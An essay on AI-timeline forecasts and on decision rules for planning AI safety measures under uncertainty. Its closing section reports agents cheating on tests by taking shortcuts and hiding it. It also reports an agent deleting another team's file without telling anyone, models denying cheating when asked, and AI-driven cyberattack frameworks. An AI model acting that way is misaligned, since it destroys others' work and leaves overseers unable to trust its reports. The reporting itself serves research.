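The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel forecast AGI again in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts'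 median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without the condition attached to it. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20 per cent chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The overall chance reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because medians from a group don't combine exactly.

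Experts and superforecasters are still raising their estimates of AI's impact. The institute asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The way a panel's questions are asked can also make its forecasts misleading. LEAP asked experts to estimate what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The two measures are different because if every expert were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of it being the majority view would be zero. Readers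 pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected it.

### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus pools forecasts from anyone and scores them for accuracy. Its users have a good record on short, well-defined questions, and they react to news faster than an annual survey can. Their forecast date for AGI is earlier than LEAP's partly because the platform needs a test that someone can check, and a narrow test is easier to pass.

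On sites where people bet money, prices can also understate the chance of distant events, because traders could earn a return on their money elsewhere. A trader who is certain that AGI will exist by 2050, and who can earn 5 per cent a year on other investments, should pay no more than about 31 cents today for a contract that pays a dollar in 2050. Anyone reading that price as a probability would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 31 per cent.

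Skill at forecasting short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. In a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, superforecasters and specialists argued for months and still disagreed widely about AI.

### Models of computing power

Cotra's model, published in 2020, works in three steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI system of similar power.
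3. Project when a developer could afford that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets.

The assumptions in Cotra's model are easy to inspect, and Cotra was right to treat computing power as a main driver of progress. But algorithms improved and spending grew faster than Cotra had assumed, so the model's original forecast dates now look too late.

The weakest part of the model is its comparison with the brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several powers of ten, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce general intelligence. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as it has recently, a 10,000-fold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by about four years. The same error moves it by about 13 years if effective compute only doubles each year, and by about 23 years if it grows 1.5-fold. The model is therefore least reliable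 if progress slows, one of the possibilities planners most want to know about.

### Extending the trend

Trend extrapolation needs fewer assumptions and has the best recent record. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues projected METR's time horizon in two ways. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, AI would manage week-long tasks in the late 2020s. If the recent, faster growth continued, it could do so in late 2026 or early 2027. In November, METR measured a horizon of about a working week, so the faster projection was right.

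However, extrapolation gave two answers several years apart, and someone still had to choose between them. It also cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Forecasters who could see the trend still guessed too low. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year, the longest task AI could do with 80 per cent success would take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours. By November the figure was probably around seven hours, assuming success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5. The median expert had not expected it to reach eight hours until 2030.

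### Older forecasts, too early and too late

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction.

The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 and LEAP's experts in 2026 both gave a median of 24 years ahead. This may be coincidence, and the 95 predictions were a small and mostly informal collection. Still, people tend to give a date about two decades away when they don't know, so these medians may be less informative than the size of the surveys suggests.

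Forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low than too high. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best system to score about 13 per cent on competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and it scored 50 per cent. On an exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57 per cent, and the result was 68 per cent. Progress was slower than they expected on one test, which measured whether AI could recognise images altered to fool it. In the round that Steinhardt scored in 2023, forecasters still tended to underestimate progress, but by less.

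Past forecasters often expected human-level AI too soon, yet underestimated how well AI would do on tests in the next year. They could make both errors because AI has repeatedly passed tests that people thought would require general intelligence, and then turned out not to have it.

Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the better individual forecasting records. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted AI's next five years, year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it almost entirely right. The post also lists some errors, including a predicted wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive and American limits on chip exports, which were predicted for 2024 but came in 2022. The blog's author also worked on *AI 2027*, so the review is not independent. Many people wrote forecasts in 2021, and the successful ones get more attention.

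### How the dates in AI 2027 have moved

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to arrive after 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they chose 2027 because it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, Lifland said, but changing the dates would have been a lot of work.

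Their forecasts have since moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Medians for strong AGI of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Thomas Larsen) |
| November 2025 | The same medians move to 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier. Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50 per cent chance before 2029 |
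| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines automated coding as the point when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Strong AGI comes later still, and can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply.

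The team also graded its own scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to 75 per cent. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

These scores depend on how the graders combine the results. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. In one category, how much AI speeds up AI research, progress had run at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace, and the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this measure matters most. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied there that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story, so the actual trend had a similar slope but started lower. Their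 explanation is fair, but overestimating the starting point is also a forecasting error.

The scenario got some details nearly right. It put Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project now estimates the gap at about seven months. But it also predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by then, which has not happened. This is a good record for such a detailed story. However, the extraordinary events begin in 2027, and getting 2025 and 2026 roughly right is only weak evidence that they will happen.

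The latest revision came on 10 November, in response to METR's findings about Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (about 2^0.8), based on the doubled pace and AI's share of the acceleration, about 80 per cent. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

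The forecasters used several methods to reach the new dates. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold figure, their full model gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher.

Revising a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but this revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up factor of about 1.2 or 2.4. In August the team had been reassured that three methods gave similar dates for automated coding. The same few people had chosen the inputs for all three, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

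### A prediction that both camps shared

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* reports the predictions that the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams agreed on in November 2025. They expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025. Strong AGI would probably not exist, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" on this point. People would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

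Eleven months later, a Claude model found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis without human input. Whether this disproves the prediction depends on what "independently" means. If it means finding something new without help once someone has posed the question, AI has already done it in mathematics, more than two years before the prediction's date. If it means choosing a worthwhile question and completing a whole project, the prediction may still hold. AI agents failed at that kind of work in Narayanan and Kapoor's experiment earlier in 2026.

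Read in the ordinary way, the prediction was wrong about mathematics and remains open for sciences that need experiments. A forecast isn't safe to rely on just because opponents agree on it. Here both sides had watched the same systems in 2025, and both underestimated how soon those systems' successors would make discoveries. Neither side had said what would count as a discovery, so either could now claim to have been right.

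### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of AI progress can affect the progress they predict. A prediction of rapid progress may attract investors and researchers, who then speed it up. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would double every two years. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chipmakers began to plan around it because each expected its rivals to keep up.

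A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. If companies did so, the superhuman researcher would not arrive in 2027, and the forecast might look wrong because people had acted on it. Since August, the team has therefore forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but it makes the forecasts harder to check. If no such system exists by the start of 2028, people will have to argue about whether the forecast was wrong or someone slowed development.

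### Forecasters' ties to the industry

The companies that spend most on AI also make some of the boldest predictions about it. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. A company that believes this has reason to invest, and once it has invested, it benefits from persuading others. Its spending is therefore not independent evidence for its predictions.

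Independent forecasters also depend on the companies for data. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and answers. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of one model on a public leaderboard and released a different version.

The AI Futures Project uses surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimate how much AI speeds up their coding. Their estimate rose from 1.25 times in September 2025 to 4 times in April 2026. The team accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that the growth would still be real unless the exaggeration had grown too. That reasoning is sound, but the first figure was a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a different kind of average from a later survey, so some of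 the increase may come from the change in method.

Forecasters may share errors for reasons other than financial interest. They read one another's work, and many know one another and people at AI companies. If most of them make the same mistake, averaging their answers won't remove it.

### Which signals are more robust

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence about how soon AGI might arrive:

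| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AI needs it, but it does not guarantee ability |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions differ, and the forecasters may be biased |
| Continued gains from larger systems | Medium | New methods or tests could break the pattern |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter a lot |
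| Economic effects | Low | Nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

"High" means that a signal is consistent and comes from fairly independent sources. It doesn't mean that anyone can read a date from it.

The rating for investment looks too high. Companies may spend because they fear falling behind a rival, as Sarma and colleagues themselves point out, and the autumn's fall in share prices shows how quickly investors' confidence can change. The rating for growth in computing power is justified, since outsiders can estimate how many chips companies sell. Forecasts have shifted towards earlier dates, but surveys, platforms and models have all been responding to the same few years of progress, so they are only partly independent.

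Specific dates deserve their low rating because well-informed people disagree about them by two decades. LEAP's experts put AGI around 2050, while the AI Futures Project thinks that AI may well outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The earlier date is for the more demanding level of ability, so definitions don't explain the gap. Some of it arises because LEAP asked its question six months before METR's findings about Anthropic, and because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, but most of it is simply disagreement.

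## What does it cost to plan for the wrong trajectory?

Informed forecasts of AI differ by decades, so many safety planners will prepare for a future that doesn't arrive. If progress is faster than planners expect, they may have no defences ready when dangerous systems appear. If it is slower, they may have wasted money, held back useful products and lost the public's trust. Which mistake is worse depends on what preparations they make.

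### The asymmetry argument

Many people who work on AI safety think being unprepared for fast progress is far worse than preparing too early. On this view, governments and companies should prepare even if they consider fast progress unlikely. Sarma and colleagues explain this asymmetry argument by comparing two cases. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems could come into use without safeguards while regulators improvise. If the transformation comes in 2050 but preparation began in the 2020s, the obvious cost is paying early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which would have been useful anyway.

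One argument against preparing for a speculative danger is that it takes money and staff away from present ones. Rules that come too soon may also favour large companies over start-ups and open-source developers, and may stop people using AI for defence. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because they are spread across everyone and nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged. The argument for preparing can also justify almost any spending, since a planner can always point to a catastrophe that would be worse than the expense.

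Some simple algebra shows where that last objection is right. Preparing now has a lower expected cost than waiting if:

p > c / (c + b)

Here p is the chance of fast progress, c is what preparing costs if progress is slow, and b is what it saves if progress is fast. If c is 5 and b is 80, preparing is worthwhile when p is above 5.9 per cent. If c is still 5 but b is a million, p only has to be above 0.0005 per cent, so the spending would be justified under any realistic forecast.

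But b is the harm a measure would prevent, which may be much less than the harm at stake. A measure that costs 5 and reduces a loss of 100 to 99 is worthwhile only if the chance of fast progress is above 83 per cent. So people who use the asymmetry argument need to show both that the danger is large and that their measure would work.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each is the total loss from a plan, including its cost and any harm it fails to prevent.

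| Plan | Loss if progress is fast | Loss if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 20 | 5 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Staged plan | 35 | 2 |

Under the staged plan, a government pays for some expertise and monitoring now and takes the expensive steps only if it sees evidence of fast progress. A plan's expected loss is the sum of its losses under each trajectory, weighted by that trajectory's probability.

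| Chance of fast progress | Prepare now | Wait | Staged plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | Wait |
| 10 per cent | 6.5 | 10.0 | 5.3 | Staged plan |
| 30 per cent | 9.5 | 30.0 | 11.9 | Prepare now |

Preparing now is better than waiting if the probability of a larger shift is above 5.9 per cent, the threshold given by the formula. Of the three plans, the staged plan is best between about 3 and 17 per cent, and preparing now is best above that.

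With these losses, waiting makes sense only for a planner who is at least 97 per cent sure that progress will be slow. Planners can therefore disagree a great deal about the future and still agree on what to do. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. A planner who counted either event as fast progress would prepare now under both forecasts.

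### When early action does harm

Critics of the asymmetry argument mostly dispute the first table's estimate that preparing costs 5 in a slow world. If it costs 40 instead, preparing beats waiting only when the chance of fast progress is above 33 per cent, and the two forecasts then lead to different choices between them. The staged plan does better than either preparing or waiting when that chance is between about 3 and 72 per cent, provided that the plan still costs only 2 in a slow world and the evidence arrives in time.

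Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They mainly mean "nonproliferation", which covers licences, bans on models that anyone can download, and other limits on who can have powerful AI. Such limits would leave a few companies in control of the market. If most products then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

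The opposite policy also has risks. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and more competition, but accept that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore doubt that compromise would work. A weak licensing law, for example, might entrench the largest companies without containing a superintelligence.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) use encryption as a precedent for AI. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that officials should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation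 would delay the spread of dangerous AI abilities by a few months at most, because open models follow closely behind the leading ones.

Encryption is a useful warning about overreach, but society could live with the harms that officials feared from it, so it is weak evidence about a technology whose harms might be much worse. A few months could also be valuable if defenders used them to repair vulnerable systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help in this way. Their argument is therefore strong against broad, permanent restrictions but weak against short delays. It also doesn't apply to most of what Sarma and colleagues would put in place early, such as expertise and monitoring, which Kapoor and Narayanan want too. Much of the dispute over the asymmetry argument arises because people use "prepare" to mean both hiring inspectors and banning models.

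Premature rules can turn people against later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor write that opponents of strict AI regulation came together in 2024 during the debate over California's AI safety bill, and that many of the scholars among them thought the government was overstepping its authority. The governor vetoed the bill. But in 2025 California passed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, so the backlash didn't prevent regulation for long.

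### The cost of false alarms

A warning that doesn't come true may make people less willing to listen to the next one. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would misuse it. OpenAI released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little damage, but sceptics have cited it ever since as an example of exaggerated alarm.

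Forecasters can also seem wrong when they change their dates. Sarma and colleagues regard the move in late 2025 towards later dates as a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence, and think it matters little to planners whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. But an official who remembers only the title *AI 2027* may think the forecast failed. Even someone who correctly gives fast progress a 20 per cent chance will seem to have been wrong in the 80 per cent of cases where it doesn't happen.

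A false alarm also reduces trust, which the first table leaves out. Suppose officials act on 80 per cent of warnings before a false alarm and 60 per cent after it. In a fast world, the loss is 20 if they act and 100 if they ignore the warning, so the expected loss in the next real emergency rises from 36 to 52. If there is a 30 per cent chance of such an emergency, the false alarm adds about 5 units of expected loss (0.3 × 16). Adding this to the table doubles the loss from preparing in a slow world and raises the break-even point from 5.9 to about 11 per cent. On these numbers, false alarms weaken the case for preparing but don't overturn it. Planners can limit the loss of trust by saying clearly that they are insuring against something that probably won't happen.

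### The evidence dilemma

A staged plan avoids most of the downside of acting too early, but it depends on evidence arriving in time. Planners therefore still face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and acting too late. Bengio (2025) warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that if a government waits, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm.

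That document was completed on 5 December 2024 and published in January 2025. In between, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach. Bengio therefore had to add a note saying that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why evidence about AI emerges slowly. Developers know what went into their models and what went wrong in testing, but they keep much of this private. They also use internal systems stronger than any that outsiders can examine. Laboratory tests can miss problems that appear in use. In one study, models that developers had adjusted to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, with errors such as unsafe medical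 advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests.

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress sped up around October 2025, but the public learned of this only in November 2026, a delay of about 13 months.

Governments that act early have trouble choosing what to regulate. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold doesn't measure. By the time a law takes effect, the measure it relies on may no longer indicate how dangerous a model is.

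If evidence often comes late, the staged plan loses much of its appeal. Return to the first table, where preparing costs only 5 in a slow world, and suppose that the warning comes too late half the time. When it does, the loss is 100, as if the government had waited. The staged plan's average loss in a fast world rises from 35 to 67.5, and the range in which it is best almost vanishes:

| Share of warnings that come too late | Chance of fast progress at which the staged plan is best |
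|---|---|
| None | 3.0 to 16.7 per cent |
| A quarter | 3.9 to 8.8 per cent |
| Half | 5.8 to 5.9 per cent |
| More than 51 per cent | Never |

A warning also fails if nobody acts on it. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional examinations and reached many other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but that no single one changed policy dramatically.

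Still, planners don't have to treat every risk the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms. But it defers some risks until researchers know more about the abilities behind them, because the worry may prove unfounded and safeguards are easier to design once an ability is understood. The plan relies partly on the observation that AI's abilities don't usually make large jumps when the resources behind them grow smoothly.

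Deferring work on a risk until warning signs appear is reasonable, but planners can still run out of time if progress speeds up, even without sudden jumps. If progress becomes twice as fast, a sign that used to appear two years before a dangerous ability will appear only one year before it. A safeguard that takes 18 months to build would then be late. Deferring is therefore safest when the safeguard is quick to build.

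Governments can also look for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that demanding "enough" evidence before acting can prevent necessary action. It cites early research on the ozone layer and global warming, where scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it and their predictions prompted people to look for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing the safety bill, proposes public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents in response to the evidence dilemma.

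The first table shows the most that such evidence could be worth. At a 10 per cent chance of fast progress, a planner who knew the trajectory would prepare only in the fast world, for an expected loss of 2. The best plan without that knowledge has an expected loss of 5.3. Perfect evidence would therefore be worth 3.3 units, and imperfect evidence less. Evidence is worth nothing to a government that can't act on it, which is why *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and scale up their response. Building that capacity can take years. Sarma and colleagues give the example of unemployment insurance and retraining, which governments would have to legislate and fund well before mass job losses began.

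### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Calculating expected loss requires a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone has a sound estimate for catastrophic AI risk. There are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. By contrast, astronomers could work from the asteroid YR4's orbit when they gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question.

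This is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but planners can't avoid probabilities. Someone who waits in the first example is acting as if the chance of fast progress were below 3 per cent. Judging whether the chance is above a threshold is often easier than estimating it.

Other rules don't use probabilities. They suit "deep uncertainty", in which planners can list the possible futures but can't credibly say how likely each one is. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains the main ones. Researchers nearly all agree that a planner should drop any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. For instance, a plan with losses of 40 and 6 should be dropped because it does worse than preparing now in both worlds of the first table. There is no single best rule for choosing among the options that remain.

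Under the maximin rule, planners choose the plan with the least bad worst case. They can instead use minimax regret, which means choosing the plan whose greatest regret is smallest. A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best available plan in the same world. For example, if AI advances quickly, waiting loses 100 and preparing loses 20, so waiting has a regret of 80.

| Rule | Choice if preparing costs 5 in a slow world | Choice if it costs 40 |
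|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, with a 10 per cent chance of fast progress | Staged plan (5.3) | Staged plan (5.3) |
| Maximin | Prepare now (worst loss 20) | Staged plan (worst loss 35) |
| Minimax regret | Prepare now (greatest regret 5) | Staged plan (greatest regret 15) |

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative. If preparing cost 99 in a slow world, a planner using maximin would still prepare, because waiting could cost 100. A planner using minimax regret would wait, because the greatest regret is 80 from waiting and 99 from preparing.

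Expected loss and minimax regret tend to favour different plans when a very harmful outcome is unlikely. In the first column, the staged plan has the lower expected loss because fast progress has only a 10 per cent chance. Minimax regret does not take that probability into account, and it favours preparing. Expected loss is the better guide if a planner has good grounds for the 10 per cent figure. But if the figure is a guess and the chance could easily be 30 per cent, it is sensible to prepare and accept a slightly higher expected loss.

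Minimax regret ignores how likely each world is, so including one far-fetched world can decide the result. Dominitz and Manski warn against both "incredible certitude", which rules out possibilities without good reason, and treating so much as possible that the analysis ignores real knowledge. Adding a plan that nobody will choose can also change the answer. Suppose one plan has losses of 20 in a fast world and 40 in a slow one, and another has losses of 50 and 0. The second has the smaller greatest regret, 30 against 40. Now add a drastic plan with losses of 0 and 60. Its own greatest regret is 60, but adding it raises the second plan's to 50, so the first plan now has the smallest, still 40. An advocate could use this to make costly rules look better by proposing even costlier ones.

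Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed, puts more effort into improving the plans. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends it for AI because, under deep uncertainty, policies otherwise tend to fail in one of two ways. People can't agree on assumptions and do nothing, or they agree on a plan that breaks down when events differ from what they expected. The method works roughly like this:

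1. Take a proposed plan and test it in many plausible futures.
2. Find the conditions in which it does badly.
3. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.
4. Compare what the surviving plans give up in each future.

In the example, testing shows that the staged plan fails when warnings come late. A planner might therefore start the slowest preparations now. Suppose this adds 2 to the cost in a slow world and halves the loss from a late warning. If preparing fully would cost 40 in a slow world, the comparison becomes:

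| Plan | Fast, warning in time | Fast, warning too late | Slow | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Staged plan | 35 | 100 | 2 | 80 |
| Staged plan with a head start | 35 | 50 | 4 | 30 |

The plan with a head start has the smallest maximum regret. If half of warnings come late, it also has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of fast progress is between about 7 and 62 per cent, so people with very different forecasts could agree on it. Someone who put the chance at 5 per cent would still do slightly better by waiting. Robust decision making can't be used to talk that person out of waiting, only to show how much they stand to lose if their forecast is wrong.

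Planners can also combine the rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 model structures. It averages over uncertain numbers within each structure and uses minimax regret to choose between policies when the structures disagree. A safety planner could similarly use probabilities within each view of AI, such as normal technology or rapid transformation, and minimax regret across the views. But views of AI have been tested much less than climate models, so the result would be less reliable.

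### How much weight to give short and long timelines

Some planners give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify. If powerful AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, and governments will have little time to step in. An additional capable researcher may then make a larger difference than in a future where thousands work on the problem. A 20 per cent chance of short timelines might therefore deserve half of a team's attention.

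Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, acknowledges that these points matter but argues that long timelines also have advantages. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, researchers train other researchers, donors' money grows and people understand the problem better. The note reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035.

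Which timeline to plan for depends partly on what a planner can contribute. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably focus on shorter timelines if they want to do the most to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Funders may do better to plan for dates nearer 2035, because they can't quickly turn money into experienced researchers but might later be able to hire AI researchers in large numbers. For work on how well society would fare if it avoided a takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI, Forethought tentatively favours planning for 2045.

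An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Each timeline's weight is its probability multiplied by how much good a unit of work or money would do there, scaled so the weights add up to 100 per cent.

| Timeline | Probability | Value of a researcher's year | Researcher's weight | Value of a funder's dollar | Funder's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25 per cent | 3 | 60 per cent | 1 | 17 per cent |
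| Medium | 25 per cent | 1 | 20 per cent | 3 | 50 per cent |
| Long | 50 per cent | 0.5 | 20 per cent | 1 | 33 per cent |

The researcher and the funder have the same forecast but should plan for different dates. A researcher who gives short timelines a weight of 60 per cent in planning, because work is more valuable there, should still tell the public that such timelines are only 25 per cent likely. Otherwise the researcher will add to the false alarms.

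Nobody has good estimates of these multipliers. Forethought's two researchers tried to estimate how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. Both put its value higher on a 2035 timeline than on a 2027 one, by 29 and 54 per cent. They admit that using a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on a different day, could easily have reversed the order. Their estimates are too unreliable to set a budget by, but they do undermine the common assumption that short timelines must deserve extra weight.

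A contributor to the forum discussion *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if progress is slower, and thinks long-term work transfers less well to short timelines. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour in today's models may still help in ten years, whereas a programme for school students won't produce senior researchers by 2028. This difference favours planning for short timelines when the choice is otherwise close. But some long-term work has to start early to be useful. Forethought's examples include supporting politicians at the start of their careers and building up AI safety research in China.

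Timelines also matter to funders because much of their money is in AI shares. Forethought expects these shares to pay off best if timelines are short, and notes that longer timelines leave more room for a crash or for new companies to overtake today's leaders. A funder who holds AI shares to fund work in 2035 will therefore tend to have more money if there is little time left to spend it than if there are years of useful work to fund. Selling some of the shares would reduce that mismatch.

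## Which safety measures are worth taking on any trajectory?

Planners who disagree about how fast AI will improve may still agree on robust measures, which are worth taking on every plausible trajectory. The easiest to find are those that reduce harm AI is already causing, because this harm would continue even if progress stopped.

### Harms that need no further progress

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents to look for weaknesses in a computer network and break in. Developers originally wrote such software to help organisations test their own defences, but criminals combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access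 to commercial ones. In October attackers reportedly used a framework called Artex to compromise the European Commission.

The agents exploit familiar weaknesses, but they search faster and more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. In minutes they can find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks standard good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. For now the agents are easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier.

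The NCSC's wording leaves the size of the rise unclear, but these attacks don't depend on further progress in AI. Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, and running it will get cheaper even if no better model appears.

AI agents also do damage when nobody is attacking. They sometimes cheat by taking a shortcut that satisfies whoever is checking without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of test runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 per cent for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent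 that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without telling anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in July. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

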